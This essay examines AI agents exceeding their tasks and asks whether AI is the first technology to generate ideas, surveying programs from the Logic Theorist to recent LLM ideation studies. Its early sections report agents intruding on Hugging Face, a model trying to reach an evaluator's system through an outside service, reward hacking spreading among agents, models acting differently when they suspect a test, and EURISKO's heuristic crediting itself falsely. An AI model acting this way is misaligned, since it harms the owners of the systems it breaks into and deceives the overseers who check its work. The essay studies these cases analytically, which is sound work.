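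However, nobody planted a temptation for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One of the AISI tests was also impossible only because someone had configured it wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually used an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system. Real jobs often turn out to be impossible because somebody forgot a file or a permission, so this case may be more typical than the planned ones.

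*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints from ordinary users about agents misbehaving, mostly in minor ways. The project rates about 41% as negligible and 3.4%, or 121, as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, a language model sorted them, and the rate of misbehavior can't be calculated without knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same period. But if even a small fraction of the complaints are accurate, they show that agents overstep outside laboratories.

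A second objection is that the behaviour comes from training and prompts, and so from people. Developers reward models for passing automated checks, which also reinforces the habit of passing them by any means. Prompts can also encourage it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work.

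This explains the cheating, but it doesn't mean that anyone asked for it. A company that pays its sales staff only by commission may lead them to forge signatures, and it deserves some of the blame, but it never asked them to do it. The objection is a stronger argument against the idea that agents have goals of their own. If an agent cheats because training rewarded it for high scores, there is no need to suppose that it formed an independent wish to deceive.

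Vaid's later experiments make it harder to trace everything agents do back to a person. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% of them cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no examples. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. People built the models and wrote the prompts, but the difference between 2% and 44% came from other agents. Agents may also have influenced one another in this way before the Hugging Face attack, though METR's investigation was not designed to test this.

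Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes good results hard to trust. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own analysis, which found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts. Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. These figures draw on readings of the models' internal activity, so they can include suspicions that a model never put into words. cheema criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how the suspicion changes what the model does.

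Could suspicion account for the whole fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests? Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never oversteps when it suspects a test and is otherwise as bad as Mythos 5. If s is the share of runs in which it suspects one, then

(1 − s) × 39% = 3.1%, so s ≈ 0.92

It would have to suspect a test in about 92% of runs. That is more than twice the 43% in the audit, but the audit figure does not come from the sandbox tests, so the difference does not rule this explanation out. The explanation is less likely, however, because Opus 5.5 showed less awareness of tests than Mythos 5.2 in the audit and did almost equally well in the sandbox. Mythos 5 also had a rate of 39% despite what Anthropic reported as "significant" awareness of tests.

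Agents can also behave worse when they suspect their surroundings aren't real. An agent that thinks it is in a game may attack things it would otherwise leave alone. This is one possible explanation for the British incidents. Test results could therefore overstate the danger for some models and understate it for others.

### Why unrequested means matter

Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whether the agents were trying to improve a benchmark score or take over the world. The harm to the people affected often comes entirely from the means an agent uses, and an agent with a harmless final goal may still use harmful means. Passwords, extra access and a lack of supervision are useful for almost any difficult task, so an agent could come to seek them even during routine work such as tidying a file store.

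People also cannot forbid every bad route in advance, because they do not think of them all. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a benchmark that hides detectable shortcuts in programming tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, to test whether instructions can prevent cheats that the prompt does not anticipate. This problem hardly arises with a printing press, whose range of actions is fixed when it is built. That is a real difference between AI agents and most earlier machines, and Harari can point to it without claiming that AI has a will of its own.

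Models differ greatly in this tendency, which suggests that it is not an unavoidable result of capability. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 and oversteps much less, and AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models improved. AISI concludes that training methods, including training aimed at good behaviour, have a substantial effect. This supports Suleyman's view that builders can grant or withhold independence more than it supports Harari's view that independence is part of what AI is. But Anthropic presumably did not want Mythos 5 to use passwords from outside its sandbox, so builders do not always get the behaviour they want.

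A lower rate of overstepping can still lead to more harm, because the total also depends on how many tasks the model is given. If we use the sandbox rates purely for illustration, a model that oversteps in 39% of 1,000 tasks does so 390 times. If a company gives its successor 100,000 tasks because the rate has fallen to 3.1%, the successor oversteps 3,100 times. With that drop in rate, the total rises whenever use grows more than about 13-fold. Each overstep may also do more damage if the newer model is better at breaking into systems.

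Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview "the best-aligned model that we have released to date" but judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's safety report. The model behaved badly less often, but its abilities made its bad actions potentially more harmful. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

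## Programs that produced ideas before modern AI

The other half of the claim, that AI generates ideas, is part of a debate older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers not to expect original ideas from it, since it could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But she also wrote that it could solve problems nobody had worked out. People could make up a mathematical law, run the engine on it and get numbers they would never have thought to look for. By her standard, the original idea would presumably be the law that people made up.

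The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in a paper on whether machines can think. Turing (1950) wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He also doubted that people were so different from machines, since anyone's original work might be only "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

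Surprise is a poor test of originality, because accidents can be surprising too. Turing also argued, more convincingly, that people wrongly assume anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Chess players, for example, have spent centuries finding out what follows from rules that fit on a page or two. A machine that only works out consequences can therefore still produce results that nobody knew.

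He went on to ask a question that later programs would put to the test. An idea injected into a machine produces a response and then silence, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing compared this to an atomic pile below its critical size, in which every disturbance dies away. Above that size, one disturbance sets off more and more. The difference is easy to put in numbers. If each idea leads on average to r further ideas, and r is less than 1, a single idea produces a total of

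1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

ideas, counting itself. That is 10 ideas if r = 0.9, but if r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Turing thought that most human minds were below the threshold and a few were above it, and wondered whether anyone could build a machine that was above it too.

### New to the maker and new to history

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the British philosopher Margaret Boden separates two meanings of "new" that people often confuse. An idea can be new to the person who has it, or new to history because nobody has had it before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has an idea that is new only in the first sense. Boden considers this sense more fundamental, because whether someone else had the idea first doesn't affect how a mind came up with it. She also requires a creative idea to be surprising and valuable, which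 rules out a random string of letters.

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) says that people produce new ideas in three ways: by combining familiar ones, by exploring what an existing set of rules allows, and by changing the rules. She thinks AI has modelled all three. In her view, whether a computer could "really" be creative is a philosophical question without a clear answer.

Early programs are good test cases for Boden's distinction because their builders could list almost everything the programs started with. Whether an idea is new to a language model is much harder to know, because the idea may appear somewhere in its training text.

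### The Logic Theorist's shorter proof

The Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, tried to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. The program usually worked backwards from a theorem, searching for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the one it was trying to prove.

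For example, in one of its simplest proofs, the program had to derive "if p implies not-p, then not-p" from axioms that included "if A or A, then A". It substituted not-p for A to get "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "X implies Y" as "not-X or Y", so the program then replaced "not-p or not-p" with "p implies not-p", which completed the proof.

A program that tried every possible sequence of steps would eventually find any proof that exists, but the number of sequences grows far too quickly for this to be practical. The Logic Theorist therefore relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but sometimes fail. For example, it first tried theorems whose structure resembled the target.

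The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. For theorem 2.85, it found a new proof that was better than the original, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. The theorem states that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Simon told Russell, who was delighted. The inventors also wrote a short article listing the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was apparently unwilling to publish it, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

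Whitehead and Russell had published the theorem in 1910, so only the proof was new. But no one had found that proof before or suggested it to the program.

### How AM reached prime numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. Unlike the Logic Theorist, it did not need people to give it theorems to prove. It started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and 243 heuristics for inventing new concepts, finding examples of them and guessing how they were related.

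AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of some concept, and worked on whichever had the highest priority. Lenat calculated priority like this:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

Each R rates one reason for doing the task. A is the worth of the type of action, F the worth of the aspect of the concept that the task would fill in, and C the worth of the concept itself. If two reasons have ratings of 0.3 and 0.4, A and F are both 0.5, and C is 0.8, the priority is 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325. Because of the square root, a second reason adds less than its full rating, so several weak reasons cannot easily outweigh a strong one. Other heuristics written by Lenat determined which concepts counted as interesting and raised their worth, for example when AM had reached the same concept by two different routes.

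Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructs how AM got from lists to numbers:

1. AM had a definition of equal lists, which must contain the same items in the same order. It loosened the definition until only the length had to match.
2. A heuristic named CANONIZE then looked for a way of rewriting lists so that any two of the same length would become equal. Replacing every item with the symbol T does this: (cat, cup) and (red, blue) both become (T, T).
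3. Lists made up entirely of Ts behave like counting numbers, and Lenat named them "Numbers". AM applied its list operations to them, so that joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) amounted to adding 2 and 3.
4. AM found that some numbers, but not most, broke down into factors in only one pair. It made a concept of these numbers, which are the primes.
5. It then restricted addition to primes, found that the sums covered the even numbers, and so arrived at the conjecture that Christian Goldbach had proposed in 1742.

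All of this was new to AM, but people had already discovered it. AM also came up with a concept that Lenat had not met before, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. (The first few are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12.) The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

Critics soon asked how much of this Lenat had built in. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, found that Lenat's thesis described a simple, uniform procedure, but that some of the rules in its appendix needed abilities the procedure lacked. Readers therefore could not tell whether general heuristics or special-purpose code had taken the important steps. Lenat accepted that he had been sloppy in places, and said that the 243 rules had really been about 150 larger chunks of code. He insisted that the overall procedure worked as he had described it and that his descriptions of the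 rules were at fault.

Haase objects to the third step because a list of Ts is a number only to someone who sees it as one, and Lenat made that connection by choosing the name. Haase grants that one could dismiss this as a philosophical complaint, but he also found a practical fault. CANONIZE could detect only a few simple kinds of difference between lists, such as reordered or added items, and the lists of Ts it produced had no structure left for it to work on. AM used CANONIZE only once.

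AM stored its concepts as short programs in the programming language LISP and invented new ones by making small changes to the code. Lenat and Brown's own explanation for its results, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, was that LISP is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a useful mathematical function often produces another useful one. When Lenat had a program make the same sorts of changes to heuristics, the results were nearly always useless or worse.

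AM deserves less credit under each of these explanations, but for different reasons. If Lenat tailored the rules to lead to numbers, he made the discovery and the program retraced his steps. If LISP happened to suit mathematics, AM was exploring, but at random in a place where interesting ideas were common. AM's progress slowed because it could not invent good heuristics for the new areas it opened up. In Turing's terms, it stayed below the critical size. Few researchers managed to build on it, according to an abstract from the University of Edinburgh.

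### EURISKO and the trillion-credit fleet

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts that it could modify like any others. He split each heuristic into dozens of small labelled parts, so that the heuristic would usually still make sense after one part was changed. Every concept had a worth between 0 and 1,000.

The best-known test of the program was a science-fiction wargame, *Traveller*. Tournament players spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that he typed in 146 concepts to describe the game. The program then altered fleets, ran simulated battles between them, and looked for rules that favoured the winner's design over the loser's. Energy guns, for instance, began with a worth of 500, which fell to 100 after dozens of battles because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune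 to them.

Lenat gave EURISKO a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had found a similar fleet to be best in their own computer runs, and most players brought something like it. EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. The enemy's smaller fleet could not sustain such losses, and by the fourth exchange EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1.

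Some of EURISKO's ideas came from accidents. One otherwise hopeless fleet could never quite lose because it included a lifeboat too small and agile to hit. EURISKO made a practice of including such a ship, then searched for a design that could destroy one. It also exploited the game's rule that a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. It designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

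EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, though nobody involved had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armour. Experienced players jeered at both fleets.

Lenat divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and the program, and thought neither could have won alone. Each morning he went through the night's results, threw out heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. The win is still better evidence of originality than AM provides, because EURISKO's fleets faced opponents who were trying to win, while Lenat himself was the main judge of whether AM's concepts were any good.

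Lenat also admitted that the program had found loopholes in the rules, not insights into naval warfare. This resembles the reward hacking of today's AI agents, except that exploiting the rules of a wargame is a fair way to win it. H59, one of the first new heuristics EURISKO discovered, gained its high score unfairly. Its worth quickly reached 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat could not see why until he watched it closely. Whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Such tricks were hard to block because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not change.

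### Programs that did science

BACON, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Simon and others, searched for laws in tables of numbers. Its main heuristics were to record a constant quantity as a law, to divide one quantity by another if both rose together, and to multiply them if one rose while the other fell.

The table shows these heuristics applied to data on the planets. D is a planet's average distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to orbit it, both relative to Earth's.

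| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law of planetary motion states.

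Kepler found his third law of planetary motion in 1618, more than twenty years after he first published on the subject, whereas the program BACON needed three steps. Critics replied that BACON had been given the two columns of data that mattered. Kepler had to pick them out from everything else he might have measured about a planet, such as its brightness, colour or size, and he had to believe that there was a law to find. An experiment by Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon (1990) lends some support to the critics. They gave 14 people the same two columns without saying what the numbers were, and four of them found the law in a laboratory session. This suggests that the arithmetic was probably not the hardest part of Kepler's work.

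BACON did only one part of a scientist's job, and the law it rediscovered was already in the textbooks. It also didn't start from nothing, but scientists seldom do. Kepler relied on astronomical tables that others had compiled, and most researchers learn from their teachers which quantities to measure.

Meta-DENDRAL, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, found new rules in chemistry. Chemists identify a substance partly by breaking up its molecules and weighing the fragments. An earlier program, DENDRAL, used known rules about where molecules break to work out a molecule's structure. Meta-DENDRAL looked for such rules. It took molecules of known structure and worked out which breaks could explain the measured fragments. It then started from a very general rule, such as "any bond can break", and added details about the neighbouring atoms as long as they improved the fit. It merged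 overlapping rules and dropped those that predicted fragments nobody had observed. In 1976 Bruce Buchanan and colleagues published rules the program had found for three families of steroids, for which no such rules had been published before. People had chosen the molecules and the vocabulary for describing them.

Lenat also recognised that a program that checks its ideas only against a simulation is limited by the theory built into it. Given a simulator based on Newton's physics, he wrote, a program might rediscover Newton's laws but not Einstein's. The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, avoided this limit by doing real experiments. Biochemists knew of some reactions in baker's yeast without knowing which genes were responsible. Adam looked up genes that did the same job in other species, searched for similar ones in yeast, and predicted how yeast without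 a suspected gene would grow when fed certain chemicals. Its robotic equipment then grew the yeast, measured it, and supplied the results for the next round. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. King's team confirmed its conclusions by hand. Technicians restocked the machine and removed the waste, but no one chose the individual experiments.

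### Drawings and music

The British painter Harold Cohen also built a program of this kind, AARON, which he worked on from the early 1970s until his death in 2016. It made drawings, and later paintings, from rules about things like closed shapes, plants and human figures. AARON never made the same picture twice, but in Boden's terms it was exploring a style. New kinds of picture generally came only after Cohen transformed that style by rewriting the rules.

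Lovelace had suggested that the Analytical Engine might one day compose music. In 1981 the American composer David Cope began writing a program that cut a composer's works into short fragments, classified each by its musical function, and assembled new pieces from them. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces, one by Bach, one by the program in Bach's style, and one by Steve Larson, a music professor there. The audience thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer. Harari tells this story in his earlier book *Homo Deus*, so he knew that machines were producing new work long before ChatGPT.

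### Whether they make modern AI less of a break

All of these programs were AI, so they are not counterexamples to the claim that AI is the first technology to generate ideas. Newell and Simon, for example, presented the Logic Theorist at the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name.

The Eureka, a clockwork machine that John Clark exhibited in London in 1845, might count as a technology that generated ideas before AI. It composed lines of Latin verse by picking one word for each of six positions, and Clark had chosen the words so that every combination would scan and make grammatical sense. Unlike a printing press, it produced lines that nobody had written, but it could not tell a good line from a bad one. If those lines count as ideas, AI was not the first technology to generate them. Excluding them requires a stricter standard than novelty, perhaps that the machine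 must also test what it produces, which EURISKO and Adam would meet.

The age of these programs is a bigger problem for Harari's claim than the Eureka is. If "AI" covers everything since 1956, technology has been generating ideas for seventy years. If it covers only recent systems such as language models, they were not the first to do so. In either case, machines produced ideas for half a century without that ability alone causing a break with earlier technology.

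Harari could reply that these programs were too narrow to count. EURISKO could not have designed a fleet without Lenat's 146 concepts, and BACON could not have written a hymn. Lenat wrote that a suitable field should be one that people had explored very little, where the program could run or simulate experiments and good ideas were neither too easy nor too hard to find. In circuit design, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. He wrote that a rate of one in a billion would have put the task beyond the computers of the 1980s. Few subjects meet all these conditions, whereas a language model can be given any task that people can describe in words.

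This is a good reply, but it implies that the breadth of the ability is new, rather than the ability itself. The claim that AI is the first technology that can generate ideas about almost anything is more plausible than Harari's, and the quality of those ideas is an important part of it.

Decades of harmless programs don't rule out an abrupt change either. A nuclear pile just below its critical size stays safe indefinitely, but its past behaviour gives little warning of what a slightly larger one would do. By the formula above, raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the total from 10 ideas to 100, and raising it to 1 removes the limit. AM and EURISKO stopped producing good ideas until Lenat stepped in, so they are poor evidence about a machine that could keep building on its ideas without help.

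## Experiments comparing ideas from AI and from people

Language models can handle a much wider range of tasks than EURISKO or BACON, so researchers can give models and people the same task and ask judges who don't know the source to compare the results. The best-known of these experiments tested models from 2023 and 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### Research proposals under blind review

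In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas from people who study how computers process language. They paid 49 researchers $300 each to propose a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as social bias or factual accuracy. The model wrote proposals on the same topics with the same template. Software then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small trial, experts who judged whether a proposal came from a person or the model were right only half the time, no better than guessing.

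Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the people's averaged 4.84, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but chance could explain both differences.

However, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that each person contributed one idea, while the AI's entries were selected from a large pool. The model produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and only about 200 remained after the software removed near-duplicates. Claude then compared these in pairs over five rounds to find the best. Most of the people had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on.

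Filtering could account for much of the AI's lead in novelty, even if the software judged ideas poorly. It picked 49 ideas from about 1,400 across the seven topics, or the top 3.5%. If scores follow a bell curve, a perfect judge would raise the average by about 2.2 standard deviations. A judge whose rankings had a correlation of only 0.2 with the reviewers' novelty scores would still raise it by 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the AI ideas' novelty scores was 1.39, so that is about 0.6 points, most of the gap between the AI and the people. The real correlation is unknown.

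The filtering was automatic, so it does not count against the claim that AI generates ideas on its own. But people chose the topics, wrote the template and six worked examples, and designed the contest. Si also picked 49 of the AI's proposals by hand, only 17 of which the software had also chosen. The hand-picked set scored 5.81 for novelty, slightly more than the software's set, and 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the software's. Human judgment seems to have helped more in finding good ideas than in finding new ones.

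The way people organise a model's work can also affect how its ideas are rated. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 blind comparisons between proposals from different AI systems. DeepSeek V3.2 was rated about 1,100 by itself and 1,277 inside AI-Researcher, a software framework that leads a model through several stages of work. On the usual chess scale, that gap means the version inside AI-Researcher would win about 73% of comparisons with the model alone. Every other such framework tested with DeepSeek V3.2 lowered its rating.

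### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

A reviewer who reads a proposal has to guess whether it would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, chosen at random within topics the researcher preferred. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

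| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the people's ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but with so few projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The AI's early lead disappeared, but the study did not establish that the people's ideas were better.

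The first experiment tested how promising ideas looked on paper, and the second tested how well they worked when carried out. Reviewers can give a proposal credit for work that is only planned. Six of the AI's ideas included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had found such a study exciting, and a later reviewer criticised its absence. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusion. A bigger reason for the difference between the two experiments' results was probably that the later reviewers could see whether a method beat simpler ones, how much computing it used and what its tests had left out.

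The fall in the AI's novelty score is harder to explain, because the methods had not changed. Perhaps a method looks newer before anyone has had to compare it with existing ones.

Software can now do some of this testing. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs hundreds of model-generated ideas and uses the results to guide its search for better ones. With two Claude 4.5 models, it successfully ran over 90% of the ideas in one of its test settings. Such a system doesn't depend on reviewers' first impressions, but people still choose the problem and the measure of success.

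### Borrowed ideas that looked new

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was copied and to look for the sources. They used Si and colleagues' software to generate 36 new proposals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added four examples that Si's team had published and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist. The experts scored a document 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if it took a significant part of its method from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers to check these scores. The researchers confirmed a 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Counting cases where the researchers could not be reached, the figure was 36%.

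Two of the four examples from Si's team were among the confirmed cases. One proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It closely followed a 2023 paper but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for a "weighted adjacency matrix" (a table of how strongly items are connected). The reviewers in the 2024 experiment had not noticed the similarity.

Reviewers generally call an idea new if they can't think of anything like it. Reviewers in the 2024 experiment spent about half an hour on each review, and nobody had told them to suspect copying. Even so, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers as evidence that an idea was not new. But reviewers can miss a familiar method described in unfamiliar terms, whether they rely on memory or a keyword search.

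A few missed sources could have decided the 2024 result. Suppose that 24% of the AI's ideas were borrowed, that reviewers gave them the same average of 5.64 as the rest, and that they would have given them 2 if they had known. The AI's average would then have been

0.76 × 5.64 + 0.24 × 2 ≈ 4.77

which is just below the people's 4.84. This assumes that none of the people's ideas were borrowed, and nobody checked. Gupta and Pruthi examined no human proposals, so their study can't show that AI borrows more than people do. Researchers often reinvent a method and give it a new name. Experts who have been told to find copying may also see too much of it, and the authors of the earlier papers lowered four of the scores by two points or more.

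The study's term "plagiarism" may also be stronger than the evidence supports, because a model could have arrived at an existing method independently rather than reproduced it from its training text. In Boden's terms, a method reached independently would be new to the model, though not to history.

Automatic checks would not have solved the problem. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise existing papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when it was given the original, but only 51% when it had to search for it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it was given.

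### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to one idea raised novelty scores by 5.4%, and access to up to five raised them by 8.1%. Less creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

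The stories by writers with access to AI also resembled one another more. To measure this, Doshi and Hauser used a model that turns each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The researchers compared each story with the average of the others in its group and multiplied the result by 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These are small changes, equal to 10.7% and 8.9% of the range among stories written without AI. Later papers sometimes describe these percentages as increases in similarity itself, which would be far larger.

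Other studies have also found less variety in work produced by or with AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work in which an essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as one by GPT-4. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that working with AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 without one extreme result.

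The effect may depend on how people use the AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) noted that Doshi and Hauser had used the same prompt to produce ideas for every writer. Wan and Kalman ran one such prompt 30 times, and the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had GPT-4o write as ten invented characters, such as Carlos, a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 83. Stories that people wrote from these more varied plots were not significantly more alike than stories by people working alone. With only 97 stories, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that part of the sameness came from the prompt.

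Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied what happens as more people use the same AI, a Qwen3 model from 2025. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, that a cloud was drifting past, and that aliens were draining the stars' energy. The model's answers included a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

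If a share x of people use the AI, the average difference between two answers is

diversity = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

H is the average difference between two answers by people working alone, A is the same measure for two answers made with AI, and B is for one of each. Diversity is the average difference between any two answers in the whole group. If H is 0.6, A is 0.2 and B is 0.5, diversity falls from 0.6 to 0.45 when half of the people use AI, and to 0.2 when everyone does. But if answers made with AI are very unlike those made without it, so that B is 0.7, diversity rises slightly to 0.61 when a tenth of people use AI. AI can therefore increase diversity when a few people use it, even though it would reduce diversity if everyone did.

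In the experiment, as people used the AI more, quality generally rose and diversity fell, most steeply if they simply copied the AI's answers. Working with the AI in smaller steps and using a mixture of models helped preserve diversity. But *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) reports that different companies' models also tend to give similar creative answers, so mixing models has limits.

A story can also seem more varied on its own while adding less variety to a collection. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories for which AI did most of the creative work combined an average of 4.07 genres, compared with 3.45 for stories written without AI. But the AI-led stories drew less on the writers' own experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime.

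### Results with newer models

Results from 2026 experiments differ somewhat from the 2024 result. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and had them propose new work in four areas of computing. Eleven experts reviewed 96 of the proposals and 96 papers that people published in 2026, without being told which were which. The people's work scored higher overall, by 49 to 39 out of 100. The gap was largest for expected success, at 71 to 50.

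This apparent reversal came from a different kind of contest. The people's ideas had already been judged worth carrying out and publishing, which removes many bad ones, while the AI's proposals had not won a tournament. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI's proposals as AI-written, so the review was less blind than in 2024. The six models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were not the strongest available. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the people for the contribution its ideas would make, by 64 to 54, but lower for expected success. That result, based on only 16 proposals, resembles the 2025 finding that attractive ideas often disappoint.

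Zhong and colleagues also checked how often the AI's ideas matched what researchers later did. The rate was only 18% of the rate at which the 2026 papers matched one another. Matching is a poor measure of quality, since the model with the most matches, Llama 4 Scout, got the worst reviews. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) reports much more success on an easier test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the earlier papers that a leading 2025 paper had built on, and had ten attempts to come up with that paper's main idea. It succeeded in 49% of 77 cases, according to an AI judge. But choosing which papers to combine is a large part of the work, and that had been done for the model, just as BACON's users had already picked out the two columns that mattered.

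In economics, AI-written research seems weaker in its ideas than in its execution. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-written papers scored 2.23 standard deviations below people's on the quality of the idea and 0.90 below on its execution. An economist has to find a question worth asking about the world, whereas Si and colleagues asked for prompting methods on topics they had already chosen.

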